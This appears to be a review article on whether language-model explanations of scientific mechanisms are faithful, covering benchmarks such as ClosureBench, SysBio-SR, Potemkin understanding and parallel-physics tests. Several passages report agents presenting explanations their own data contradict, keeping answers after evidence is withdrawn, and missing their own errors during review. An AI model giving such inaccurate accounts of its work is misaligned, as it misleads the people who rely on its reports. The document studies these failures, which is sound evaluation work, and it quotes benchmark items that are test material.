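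The mistake is understandable because diffusion and a simple reaction that removes the quantity both make a ripple fade. If the ripple repeats *q* times over some fixed distance, the reaction shrinks it as e^(−ct) and diffusion shrinks it as e^(−Dq²t), where *c* and *D* are constants and *t* is time. Diffusion therefore removes fine ripples much faster than broad ones, while the reaction shrinks both at the same rate. The fading that Gemini reported was real but was not enough to identify the process, and nonlinear advection distorts the pattern further. A grader checking the description of the image would have approved it, and only checking against the known equation revealed the wrong cause.

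Ma and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify 162 of Gemini 3 Flash's errors. The most common errors were failing to notice a visual pattern and attaching the wrong physical meaning to one. On the mechanism questions, the second kind dominated. These classifications are only a rough guide to what went wrong, because GPT-5.5 based them on explanations that Gemini wrote on request. The sample also contains only wrong answers, so we can't tell from it how often a right answer came with a wrong explanation.

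*Beyond Equation Search* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ClosureBench, a benchmark that checks written conclusions instead of multiple-choice answers. In each of its 60 tasks, one relation is missing from a set of known physical equations. The missing relation might be the rate at which heat passes between two fluids, given their temperatures and speed. An agent can run up to 30 simulations under conditions it chooses. It then proposes an equation and writes a report.

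Researchers review a list of facts about each hidden relation in advance, such as which variables matter, whether an effect rises or falls, and what happens at the extremes. A model judge compares the report's claims with this list and gives each pair 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial one or 0. If *W* is the best total from pairing each claim with at most one fact, then

mechanism insight = 2W / (number of claims + number of facts)

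Padding and omission both lower a report's score. A report that makes six claims, three of which fully match a list of four facts, scores 6/10, or 0.6. Without the three unmatched claims, it would score 6/7, or about 0.86. A report whose only claim is correct would score 2/5, or 0.4, whereas it could get a perfect mark under Havaldar and colleagues' method. A true claim that isn't on the list lowers the score as much as a false one.

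Hu, Li and colleagues tested three ways of organising an agent, each with three language models:

| Agent design | Qwen3.6-35B | GPT-5.4-mini | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (alternates reasoning and action) | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Reflexion-Exp (adds periodic reflection) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| SCOPE (several agents pursue rival conjectures) | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

SCOPE, the team's own design, gained the most with every model, but even the best combination scored less than half the maximum. Insight generally rose with the accuracy of the equations, with a correlation of about 0.9 across the nine combinations, so agents that were better at finding equations were usually better at describing them. Individual reports may still pair a good equation with a bad explanation, which these averages would not show.

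ClosureBench uses a model judge to match claims with facts, so it has some of the problems of model judges. But this judge's task is easier than most, because comparing a claim with a written fact doesn't require knowledge of the physics. Two authors also labelled 150 pairs of claims and facts themselves to check the judge.

### What a proof checker can do that a chemistry program can't

Mathematics has a much stronger check than an answer key. In Lean, a language for formal proofs, a program accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge found the proof with the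 company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, as they record in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

No reference proof existed for comparison, and the checker did not need one. It accepts any valid route, so the objection about alternative pathways doesn't apply, and it would have rejected the proof for one faulty step in 17 million lines. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. The checker also does not check a prose summary of the proof, and such a summary could be as misleading as the trained model's account of the Hofmann rearrangement.

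Most sciences can't have such a checker, because a step in a mechanism has to do more than obey the rules. It has to happen. Conservation of atoms and charge rules out some steps, but it leaves many that are lawful and never occur. In chemistry, the choice between two lawful steps usually depends on which has the lower energy barrier. If the barriers differ by ΔE (in energy per mole), the ratio of the two rates is roughly

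e^(ΔE/RT)

where *R* is the gas constant and *T* the temperature. At room temperature, a difference of 5.7 kilojoules per mole makes one step ten times faster than the other. That is less than 2% of the energy of a typical carbon–carbon bond, so a small error in a calculated barrier can pick the wrong mechanism. Programs can estimate barriers from quantum mechanics, but Bran and colleagues note that methods combining such calculations with a search for mechanisms struggle with complex systems.

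Biology is even further from having a checker, since nobody has a complete list of the rules that a cell follows. Simulated tasks like those in ClosureBench come closest to having one, because the investigators choose the laws and can look up the answer. For a real cell or battery, they have to do an experiment.

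## Changing the conditions to see whether the explanation still holds

One run of the bromobutane reaction in a large excess of hydroxide fits SN1 and SN2 equally well, however precisely a chemist measures it. The chemist can tell the two mechanisms apart by running the reaction again at a different hydroxide concentration. Similarly, in a regime-shift test of a language model's explanation, the tester works out what the explanation implies under new conditions, then checks whether the implied result occurs.

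### Why more data of the same kind is not enough

Oh and Jin illustrate the problem with neural networks that learned to detect a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on images they had not seen in training, but they relied partly on the markers that show left and right. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers correlated with the diagnosis. When researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the output changed much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. On images from new hospitals, where the markers no longer correlated with the diagnosis, performance fell by about half.

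Testing a network at new hospitals won't expose a shortcut that works in every hospital. Oh and Jin suggest that the patient's position might be one. If staff always position sick patients one way and healthy patients another, a network that detects position and a network that detects disease will give the same answers on every image collected. A single sick patient in the healthy position would distinguish them. Since no such patient turns up, researchers have to edit an image to create one or find a ward that puts everyone in the same position.

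McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, turns the same point into a short proof. Suppose two mechanisms would produce exactly the same distribution of data but give different answers to the question of interest. Any procedure that sees only the data will behave identically in both cases. Let *p₁* be the probability that it gives the answer that is right under one mechanism, and *p₂* the probability that it gives the answer that is right under the other. It can't give both answers at once, so *p₁* + *p₂* is at most 1, and

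max(1 − p₁, 1 − p₂) ≥ 1 − (p₁ + p₂)/2 ≥ 1/2

So the procedure is wrong at least half the time under at least one of the mechanisms. The bound does not depend on sample size, so more observations of the same kind would not improve it.

McCormick's example is Gregor Mendel's peas. Mendel crossed round yellow peas with wrinkled green ones, then crossed the offspring with each other. The next generation had the four combinations of shape and colour in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's explanation is that each plant has two copies of a factor for each trait, passes one on at random, and shows the dominant version (round or yellow) if it has at least one copy. McCormick compares this with a deliberately simple alternative, in which every pea has a 3/4 chance of being round and a separate 3/4 chance of being yellow, whatever its parents were. The alternative gives 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 round yellow peas and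 matches the other three proportions too.

A testcross will distinguish the two accounts, but counting more peas from this cross will not. The breeder crosses a plant that has one dominant and one recessive copy of the gene for each trait with a wrinkled green plant, which has only recessive copies. Under Mendel's account, each dominant trait then has a 1/2 chance of appearing, so each of the four combinations has a 1/4 chance, whereas the rival account still gives 9:3:3:1.

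McCormick argues that language models can turn a set of possible mechanisms into one confident story, and calls this "narrative collapse". Listing several factors doesn't necessarily avoid it. The answer also has to make clear which mechanisms are incompatible and what evidence would distinguish them.

### What the argument does not prove

McCormick's bound concerns the worst case, so it does not mean that explanations are wrong half the time. A procedure that answers "SN2" to every question about bromobutane is always right, and would fail only in an imaginary world where bromobutane reacted by SN1. It relies on outside knowledge, as do language models, which were probably trained on text about the deuterium experiments as well as the rate curves. McCormick accepts this, but asks people who report a mechanism to state the outside assumptions they depend on, including any preference for the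 simpler of two mechanisms. McCormick leaves open how often language models present one mechanism when several would fit, and the pea simulations used small neural networks instead of language models.

Oh and Jin go further and consider a model that matches the phenomenon for every possible input. Even that model might produce its outputs by a different mechanism, and changing the inputs would not reveal the difference. Chemists can look beyond inputs and outputs, for example by putting deuterium on the end carbon and seeing which way round the product comes out. Oh and Jin agree that such interventions, or independent theory, can provide evidence about the mechanism that matching outputs can't.

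In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits instead of text. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet. The forces it produced implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and the law changed depending on which slice of data was used. Evidently the model could predict orbits well without having learned anything resembling Newton's law.

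### Telling muons from electrons

Eulig applied the idea to language-model agents in June 2026. The agents worked with a simulation of one light sensor in glacial ice, like those in neutrino detectors. A charged particle gives off a faint glow, called Cherenkov light, when it moves through ice faster than light does. The agents had to find out whether the photons' arrival times could be used to distinguish electrons from muons, which are similar but heavier particles.

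At the energy in the study, a muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so only a short stretch of its track shines directly at the sensor. That light arrives in a burst lasting a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second). A thin tail follows, made up of scattered photons and light from electrons that the muon has knocked loose. An electron instead sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. One good measure is therefore the fraction of photons that arrive almost at once:

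f_early(W) = (photons arriving within W of the first) / (all photons in the event)

With a window *W* of about 1 nanosecond, muons should score higher. If 5 of an event's 14 photons, including the first, arrive within that window, the score is 5/14, or about 0.36.

The standard deviation of the arrival times, or their spread, is a more obvious measure but less dependable. The two particles have about the same spread when the track passes 10 metres from the sensor, and muons have the larger spread at 20 and 25 metres.

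Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the task 20 times, five under each of four prompts:

| Prompt | What the agent received | Right result, wrong mechanism | Chose the early-photon fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | The question, the simulator and a free choice of distances from 10 to 25 metres | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Five steps | Fixed distances, with instructions to plan plots, run simulations, refine the plots, challenge the conclusions and only then conclude | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5, with a 20-nanosecond window |
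| Measure supplied | Fixed distances, the formula and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Misleading background | Fixed distances, a partly correct claim about the spread and a false claim that electrons give more early light | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Eulig coded an episode as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" only if the agent's result reproduced when Eulig re-ran the method on the agent's own data, at the distances the agent had presented as evidence. The agent's explanation also had to contradict that data, or the agent had to claim that it held generally after testing only one or two distances. Agents that simply counted photons could not receive this code because they gave no explanation for their measure.

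The difference between 0 of 5 and 5 of 5 successes is unlikely to be luck. If five successes were spread at random among ten episodes, the chance of all five landing in the second group would be 1 in 252. But the successful agents had been given the formula, so the difference mainly shows that Claude Opus 4.6 could carry out an analysis that it did not think of unprompted. Of the 15 agents without the formula, three found a timing measure that worked across the tested distances. All three had the misleading prompt, which at least told them to compute an early fraction and the spread.

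The zero for the five-step prompt is also less encouraging than it looks. All five agents computed some version of the early fraction, but four used windows of 5 nanoseconds or more, which were too wide to isolate the initial burst. Those four found little separation and switched to photon counts or a statistical classifier, so they had no explanation that could be wrong.

### A difference in brightness that looked like timing

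Three agents with the open-ended prompt made the same mistake. Instead of counting photons in the first nanosecond, they counted those in the first 20–25% of the time between an event's first and last photons. This relative window gave very different results from a fixed one:

| Average early fraction | Electrons | Muons |
|---|---|---|
| Relative window, 10 metres | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Relative window, 25 metres | 0.51 | 0.51 |
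| Fixed 1-nanosecond window, 10 metres | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Fixed 1-nanosecond window, 17 metres | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The three agents took the first row to mean that the electron's compact shower produces more light at the leading edge. Eulig applied the fixed window, which none of the agents had tried, to the same events and found that muons produce more light there.

The relative window was mostly responding to brightness. At 10 metres, a typical electron event has 114 photons and a typical muon event has 14. Suppose each photon has a 2% chance of arriving very late. The chance that an event contains at least one such straggler is

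1 − 0.98^N

for *N* photons, which comes to about 90% for the electron event and 25% for the muon event. A straggler stretches the event's time range, so that nearly all the other photons fall within the first quarter of it. At 25 metres, both particles leave about four photons per event and the difference vanishes. In a larger sample that Eulig pooled from other episodes, it reverses slightly, to 0.53 for muons and 0.48 for electrons.

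The fixed window has a milder form of this weakness, because the first photon always counts as early. With four photons, the fraction can't fall below 0.25, which helps explain why electrons reach 0.42 at 25 metres in the pooled data. The effect is small at 10 metres. Leaving out the first photon from events of typical size would lower the muon fraction from 0.37 to roughly 0.32 and the electron fraction from 0.17 to roughly 0.16, so the muon fraction would still be much higher.

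How wrong the three agents were depends partly on how generously we read them. They mainly used the lopsidedness of the arrival times, the number of photons and the median arrival time, with the relative window as an additional measure. One sentence Eulig quotes, "electrons have a higher early fraction than muons", is true at 10 metres under the agent's own definition. It is false only if we treat it as a claim about the leading edge, as we would under Eulig's coding rule. The other two agents explicitly mentioned the leading edge, so their errors are clearer.

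### Rejecting one false claim and defending another

Like the other four agents given the misleading prompt, the agent in episode 19 compared the false claim about early light with its data and rejected it. It then chose the spread of arrival times as its best measure and said that the geometry of a muon's track produces an intrinsic spread of 10–15 nanoseconds. But its own figure for the spread at 10 metres was 6.73 nanoseconds for muons, barely more than the 6.52 for electrons.

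The agent also dismissed the early fraction on the grounds that its direction was not reliable. Its own results with a 1-nanosecond window had muons ahead at every distance:

| Distance | Muons | Electrons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 0.365 | 0.170 |
| 20 metres | 0.365 | 0.200 |
| 25 metres | 0.363 | 0.338 |

In Eulig's later analysis, removing the latest 5% of photons from each muon event cut the average spread at 10 metres from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds. Most of the spread therefore comes from a few late photons. If it came from the whole track, it should have largely survived the cut. An honesty test that ended when the agent rejected the planted claim would have given the agent full marks.

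Eulig also ran each prompt once with Gemini 2.5 Flash and once with Gemini 2.5 Pro, both Google models from 2025. Three of these eight episodes reached the right result but gave a wrong mechanism. With the five-step prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash argued that electrons produce the larger spread at every distance. Its data supported this at 10 metres (5.68 nanoseconds against 4.73 for muons) but not at 20 metres (9.10 against 10.25) or 25 metres (6.61 against 8.84). Both Gemini episodes with this prompt gave a wrong mechanism for a right result, compared with none of Claude's five, so the prompt does not reliably prevent the error.

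An earlier abstract of the paper gives 4 of 8 for the Gemini models. The difference probably comes from an episode in which Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed almost complete separation at 10 metres, although its measure did little better than chance at that distance. The final version treats this as a wrong result, which an ordinary check of the answer would catch.

### Two checks and what they miss

To catch these errors, Eulig proposes a regime-shift check. The tester uses the agent's explanation to predict the direction of an effect, such as "muons have the larger spread", at a distance the agent did not use to justify its claim. The tester then compares the prediction with simulator data, and if the prediction fails, a person reviews the claim. Nobody needs to know the right mechanism, but the check requires a simulator or experiment that people trust under the new conditions. The check flags episode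 19 and the three Gemini episodes.

The regime-shift check does not flag the three agents that used the relative window. They had noticed that their signal faded with distance and limited their claims to match, so there was no general claim to refute. For these agents, Eulig recomputes the fixed-window fraction on each agent's data and finds that it is higher for muons. This recomputation works only when someone already knows the right measure, as in a benchmark or a replication. On a new problem, an agent with a wrong explanation could therefore pass the regime-shift check just by accurately stating where its measure works.

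Together the checks flag all seven episodes, but Eulig designed them after coding those episodes, so this result does not estimate their detection rate. A mechanism that passes the checks can also still be wrong, because a wrong mechanism can give correct predictions at every distance tested.

The regime-shift check probably needs more data than Eulig suggests. Eulig proposes a single extra simulation run if the data do not already exist, but a run here has only 50 events. Pooled over many runs, muons have the larger spread at 25 metres, but 5 of 26 single runs show the reverse. One of these reversals caused a correct prediction to be flagged. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the misleading prompt, had said that muons have the larger spread, but its run at 25 metres gave 8.04 nanoseconds for muons and 8.89 for electrons. Its explanation was still poor. Even the early fraction gave an unreliable ordering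 in 11 of 26 runs at that distance, so a tester who relied on one run there could reject the correct explanation about 40% of the time.

The study is small. If the Claude episodes were a random sample, a result of 4 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 42%, but the prompts differed too much for the sample to be random. Eulig claims only that the failure exists, and the numbers in the agents' own tables support that well. All the episodes concern one physics problem, and Eulig alone coded them, after the fact. Anyone can recompute the fractions from the public data, but deciding whether a sentence makes a general claim takes judgement. Stronger models than these three have since appeared, and nobody can infer their failure rate from this study.

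### When a wrong mechanism passes

A larger benchmark shows that wrong mechanisms can also survive a change of conditions. *SysBio-SR* (Rao, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) tested symbolic regression, in which software searches for equations that fit data, on 198 published models of biological systems, such as the cell cycle. Each method received data on how the quantities in a system changed over time from one starting point, then had to predict the changes from a different starting point. For 161 of the systems, the paper also compared the reactions in the equations with the known reactions.

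They scored predictions by R², which is 1 for a perfect match, and reactions by

F1 = 2 × matched reactions / (proposed reactions + reference reactions)

where a match needs the right participants and the right form of rate law but not the right numerical constants. This is the same kind of score as ClosureBench's mechanism insight, but a program does the matching.

One of the systems is a mathematical model of a zombie outbreak. Two methods, SISR and the team's own KineSelect, both predicted the outbreak from the new starting point with an R² of 1.00. KineSelect's reactions scored 0.92 and SISR's scored 0.43. Neither method is a language model, so fluent writing played no part in the result. Similar cases were common among the good fits:

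| Method | Systems with R² of at least 0.90 from the new start | Of these, F1 below 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| KineSelect | 65 of 161 | 18 (27.7%) |
| SISR | 56 of 161 | 17 (30.4%) |
| Reactive SINDy | 16 of 161 | 7 (43.8%) |

Good predictions are some evidence that a model's equations contain the right reactions. KineSelect's average F1 was 0.66 on the systems it predicted well, compared with 0.45 overall. But more than a quarter of its good predictions came from equations that scored below 0.50 for their reactions.

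A cell-cycle model in the benchmark shows why the new starting point sometimes fails to expose the error. The true equation and KineSelect's version of it are

true: dx/dt = k₁ − k₂x⁹/(K⁸ + x⁸)

fitted: dx/dt = k₁ + k₂x − 2k₃x²

with different constants in each. The fitted equation has an R² of 0.993 and an F1 of only 0.40. When *x* is much larger than *K*, the true removal term is close to k₂x, so making *x* ten times larger makes removal ten times faster. In the fitted equation, the squared term makes it about a hundred times faster. Starting from a high enough *x* would separate the two easily, but the benchmark's new starting point evidently did not. A regime shift is useful only if it reaches conditions where the rival mechanisms disagree.

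Language-model agents can also pass a prediction test without finding the right law. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) gave a Claude Code agent data from simulated worlds with slightly altered laws of physics, then scored its predictions and its proposed law separately. With an altered law of drag, all five attempts passed the prediction test but only one recovered the law. In one attempt, the agent's own analysis put a key exponent near 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but the agent chose the familiar value of 1 because it was simpler. Its predictions from a new starting point still passed, with an error of 0.084 against a limit of 0.10. Claude agents in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) also kept their answers against the evidence, earning 77% of the credit even after the researchers had withdrawn the evidence for the right answers.

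Gravity produced the opposite result. Chauhan made it weaken with distance as 1/r^2.3 instead of 1/r², and the agent recovered the altered law in four of five attempts but passed the prediction test in only one. Chauhan suggests that small errors in the constants build up over several orbits, so the predicted position of a planet is wrong even though the law has the right form. Only 23 of the 60 planned runs have been attempted, but these cases show that a failed prediction does not always mean a wrong mechanism. Chauhan also plans to compare the predicted and true accelerations at each point, which would keep errors from accumulating.

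## Asking the model to use the explanation it gave

A student who says that hydroxide replaces bromine in a single step should also predict that doubling the hydroxide concentration doubles the rate. In an explain-then-apply test, the model has to work out what its explanation implies, whereas in a regime-shift test the tester does this. The tester then checks whether the model's answer fits the explanation it gave.

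This kind of test alone does not measure mechanistic fidelity. A model that gives the carbocation account and then predicts that extra hydroxide makes no difference is reasoning consistently from a wrong explanation. It is more puzzling when a model correctly describes the single step but still predicts no change.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) notes that asking a person to explain a principle is a quick way to judge how well they would handle many other problems. It is less clear that this works for language models.

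### Definitions that models could not apply

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will define it incorrectly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that the person can also write and recognise haikus.

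To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each relevant example or statement *x* as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let *c* be the correct interpretation and *H* the set of all interpretations that people might have. A *keystone set* *S* is a smallest set of questions for which

if f is in H and f(x) = c(x) for every x in S, then f = c

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must therefore understand the concept. But this guarantee covers only interpretations in *H*. A model's interpretation might lie outside *H*, in which case it could match *c* on every keystone question and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "Potemkin understanding", after the Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

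"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested how often models can explain a concept but fail to use it. It covered seven models and 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept (classification), write an instance that met extra constraints (generation), and change an example so that it became or stopped being an instance (editing). GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not rhyme.

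The table shows how often each model was wrong about concepts it had defined correctly.

| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
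| **Overall** | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues double the classification error rate so that guessing scores 1, which is why they report 0.55 instead of 28%. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubling makes the numbers look bigger and makes them harder to interpret. But the post's corrected table also halves the generation and editing rates, which the researchers had not doubled.

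The overall rates hide large differences between subjects. Averaged over the seven models, generation failed 71% of the time in game theory, 40% in literary techniques and 16% in psychological biases. Some of the game theory tasks required real calculation. A model might have to invent a two-player game in which, at equilibrium, the first player picks the first of two actions with a given probability *p*. The second player's payoffs must then satisfy

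p·a + (1 − p)·c = p·b + (1 − p)·d

where *a* and *b* are the second player's payoffs for each choice if the first player picks the first action, and *c* and *d* are the payoffs if the first player picks the second. A model could understand equilibrium well and still get one of these numbers wrong. DeepSeek R1 misclassified only 9% of game theory examples but failed 63% of the generation tasks, which suggests that constructing the games was much of the difficulty. The overall editing rate is also mostly a game theory result, since that subject supplied 630 of the 791 edits.

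A single definition may also be too small a keystone set. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated larger sets that also required several correct classifications, and found only modest improvement. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered all of ten more questions correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time would pass only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

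They also checked whether models' answers were consistent. Each model wrote examples and non-examples of a concept, then classified them in a separate query. The two answers conflicted about 32% of the time for GPT-4o and about 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate was far lower for the reasoning models, at 2% for DeepSeek R1 and 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini. But R1 was no better than most of the other models tested at the generation task. Perhaps it consistently misunderstood some concepts, or perhaps the extra constraints in that task caused its errors.

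In another automated test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded both those answers and versions with errors deliberately added. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on Potemkin understanding because it misses cases where a model accepts its own wrong answer. But it includes cases where a model rejects its own correct answer. In one example, a model correctly says that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marks the answer wrong. The model could just as easily have miscounted generations as misunderstood the concept.

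No one appears to have published a rerun of the benchmark on newer models, so these rates describe models from 2024 and early 2025. They are also only indirect evidence about scientific explanations, because a model can define a haiku or a bias without describing a mechanism.

### Physics that no textbook teaches

A model that explains real physics well may be repeating a textbook, and it may recall the answer to the follow-up question too. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tries to prevent this by using worlds with different physical laws. In the easiest, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration (*F = mv*), so a pushed block moves at a constant speed and stops as soon as the push ends. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster and smoke rises because it is in its nature to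 rise. In the hardest, called Decay World, every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value each second.

The models never see the laws or the names of the worlds. They receive 10 to 12 observations in everyday language, for example that a block "halts where it is" when a hand stops pulling it. They must explain these observations with rules that don't use words such as "inertia" or "energy". Each attempt has four stages: find the rules, restate them so that someone else could apply them, predict what happens in new situations, and review the work for errors. Each stage is a new session that receives only the final text from earlier stages, so the model must make its predictions from the written rules, without seeing the original observations or any hidden reasoning.

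Before running the tests, Zhang put the expected answers, pass criteria, prompts and grading scripts for each world in a file and recorded its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that changes if a single character does. An automatic check blocks undisclosed edits, so nobody can relax a criterion unnoticed after seeing the results. Two model judges, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, then graded the answers. Their disagreement rate exceeded the 25% limit in all three worlds, and a person settled the disagreements.

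One item from Decay World shows the path from description to prediction. The observations include three measurements:

- A weight on a spring swings 10 cm at first and 3.7 cm after 100 seconds.
- Sealed hot water cools from 353 to 319 kelvin in 10 seconds.
- A spinning top slows from 100 to 60.5 radians per second in 50 seconds.

The fraction that remains after each second is the same in all three cases:

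(3.7/10)^(1/100) ≈ (319/353)^(1/10) ≈ (60.5/100)^(1/50) ≈ 0.99

The model must then predict the speed of a flywheel that starts at 200 radians per second and spins for 100 seconds. The rule gives

200 × 0.99^100 ≈ 73 radians per second

In real physics, a flywheel without friction would stay at 200. Zhang found that models rarely made that mistake, but often applied the 1% loss to an unseen quantity, energy, and worked back from there. Rotational energy depends on the square of the speed, so the speed would fall by only about half a percent each second, which gives

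200 × 0.99^50 ≈ 121 radians per second

The observations rule this out, because the top would still have been spinning at about 78 radians per second after 50 seconds, not 60.5.

Zhang tested three models five times in each world. To pass, an attempt needed correct rules at the first two stages and correct predictions for every new situation. In the first two worlds, the rules also had to be well organised.

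| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv (easy) | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle (medium) | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World (hard) | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

According to Zhang, Gemini brought real physics into its rules in four of five attempts in each of the first two worlds. In Decay World, all 60 numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size. Zhang attributes all 23 errors to real physics. But the only categories were "correct", "right direction but wrong ratio" and "wrong direction", so the second could also include ordinary arithmetic errors. Comparing each wrong answer with the one the energy mistake predicts, such as 121 for the flywheel, would help separate the two causes.

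The zero for Decay World is partly due to strict scoring. If each prediction had an independent 62% chance of being right, which was the actual average, a model would get all four numerical predictions right only about 14% of the time.

### Good rules, bad predictions and the reverse

Zhang's results for individual attempts also show how often sound rules led to correct predictions. In the next table, rules count as sound if they passed both of the first two stages, regardless of how well they were organised.

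| World | Sound rules, all predictions right | Sound rules, some prediction wrong | Flawed rules, all predictions right | Flawed rules, some prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Aristotle | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Decay World | 0 | 3 | 1 | 11 |

In the *F = mv* world, models with sound rules always applied them correctly. Five of the six attempts with flawed rules also made correct predictions. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang's view that Gemini had gone back to Newton's law, because three of those five attempts were Gemini's and the predictions were based only on the written rules. Rules based on Newton's law should have given wrong answers. The graders may have marked the rules down for a missing condition or a forbidden word, since even mentioning a banned concept to reject it counted as a failure.

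One of the two misapplied explanations in Aristotle's world is doubtful too. Claude predicted that a feather in a chamber without air would fall straight down. According to the answer key, such a chamber can't exist, as Aristotle believed, but none of the 12 observations mentions a vacuum. Claude's answer follows reasonably from the rule that thicker substances slow a falling object more. The clearest cases of a model failing to use a sound explanation are therefore only the three in Decay World.

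The models were also bad at noticing their own errors. In the review stage, they reported no earlier mistake in 22 of the 30 attempts that contained one.

Chacón Sartori argues that a model's explanation can succeed without its action succeeding, and vice versa, depending on how much the model can observe. In experiments from December 2025 and January 2026, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and with GPT-5.2 as a check, the model repeatedly read measurements, proposed a cause, chose a change and received the result.

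In the first experiment, the model tried to speed up ten small programs by giving hints to the compiler, the software that turns code into instructions for a processor. It saw only rough indicators, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory (the cache miss rate). In the second, it adjusted the training of a small image-recognition network and could see the network's errors and the size of its updates directly. An explanation counted as correct if the measurement it named changed as predicted.

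| Task | Action improved the result | Explanation matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training the network | 60% | 90% |

These averages imply that at least 31% of the program changes worked despite a failed explanation (72 − 41), and at least 30% of the network changes failed despite a good one (90 − 60). In one case, the model predicted that its change would speed up a program by reducing cache misses. The program did get faster, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. In another, the model correctly diagnosed that a new training method had made the network unstable, but its remedy, limiting the size of updates, raised the error on held-out data from 0.77 to 1.17.

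Chacón Sartori concludes that the relationship between explanation and success can invert, but the averages do not show this. Within each task, good explanations may still have made successful actions more likely. The two tasks also differ in much more than what the model could see. There were 12 possible changes to the programs and 24 to the training, and compiler advice is probably better established than training advice. Chacón Sartori acknowledges these differences and does not claim that visibility caused the result.

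The success rates are also uncertain. The best speed-up in the program example was only 1.3%, and in a supplementary test of how much history to show the model, average success rates for compiler changes were 20% to 33%, far below the main figure of 72%. The failed remedy also doesn't prove that the model didn't use its diagnosis. A fair test of application needs a question whose answer follows from the explanation. Decay World meets this condition because its rule determines the flywheel's speed, but knowing that a network is unstable does not determine which of 24 changes will fix it.

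### When a failure to apply is only a slip

Psychologists and linguists distinguish *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, how well that ability shows on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that one failed task is rarely enough to show that a model lacks an ability, since extra task demands or limits on computation may have caused the failure. The explain-then-apply design therefore needs controls before anyone can infer from a wrong application that the model did not understand its explanation.

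Calculation errors are the most obvious alternative cause. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that models can explain algorithms perfectly but not carry them out reliably, and attributes this to their architecture. Letting a model run code would remove most arithmetic errors. Another control is to give a new session the correct rule and ask the same question. If a model is told that everything loses 1% per second and still answers 121 for the flywheel, the problem is not specific to rules it found itself. Zhang chose not to give models the rule because that would test a different skill, but adding this condition would show where the errors arise.

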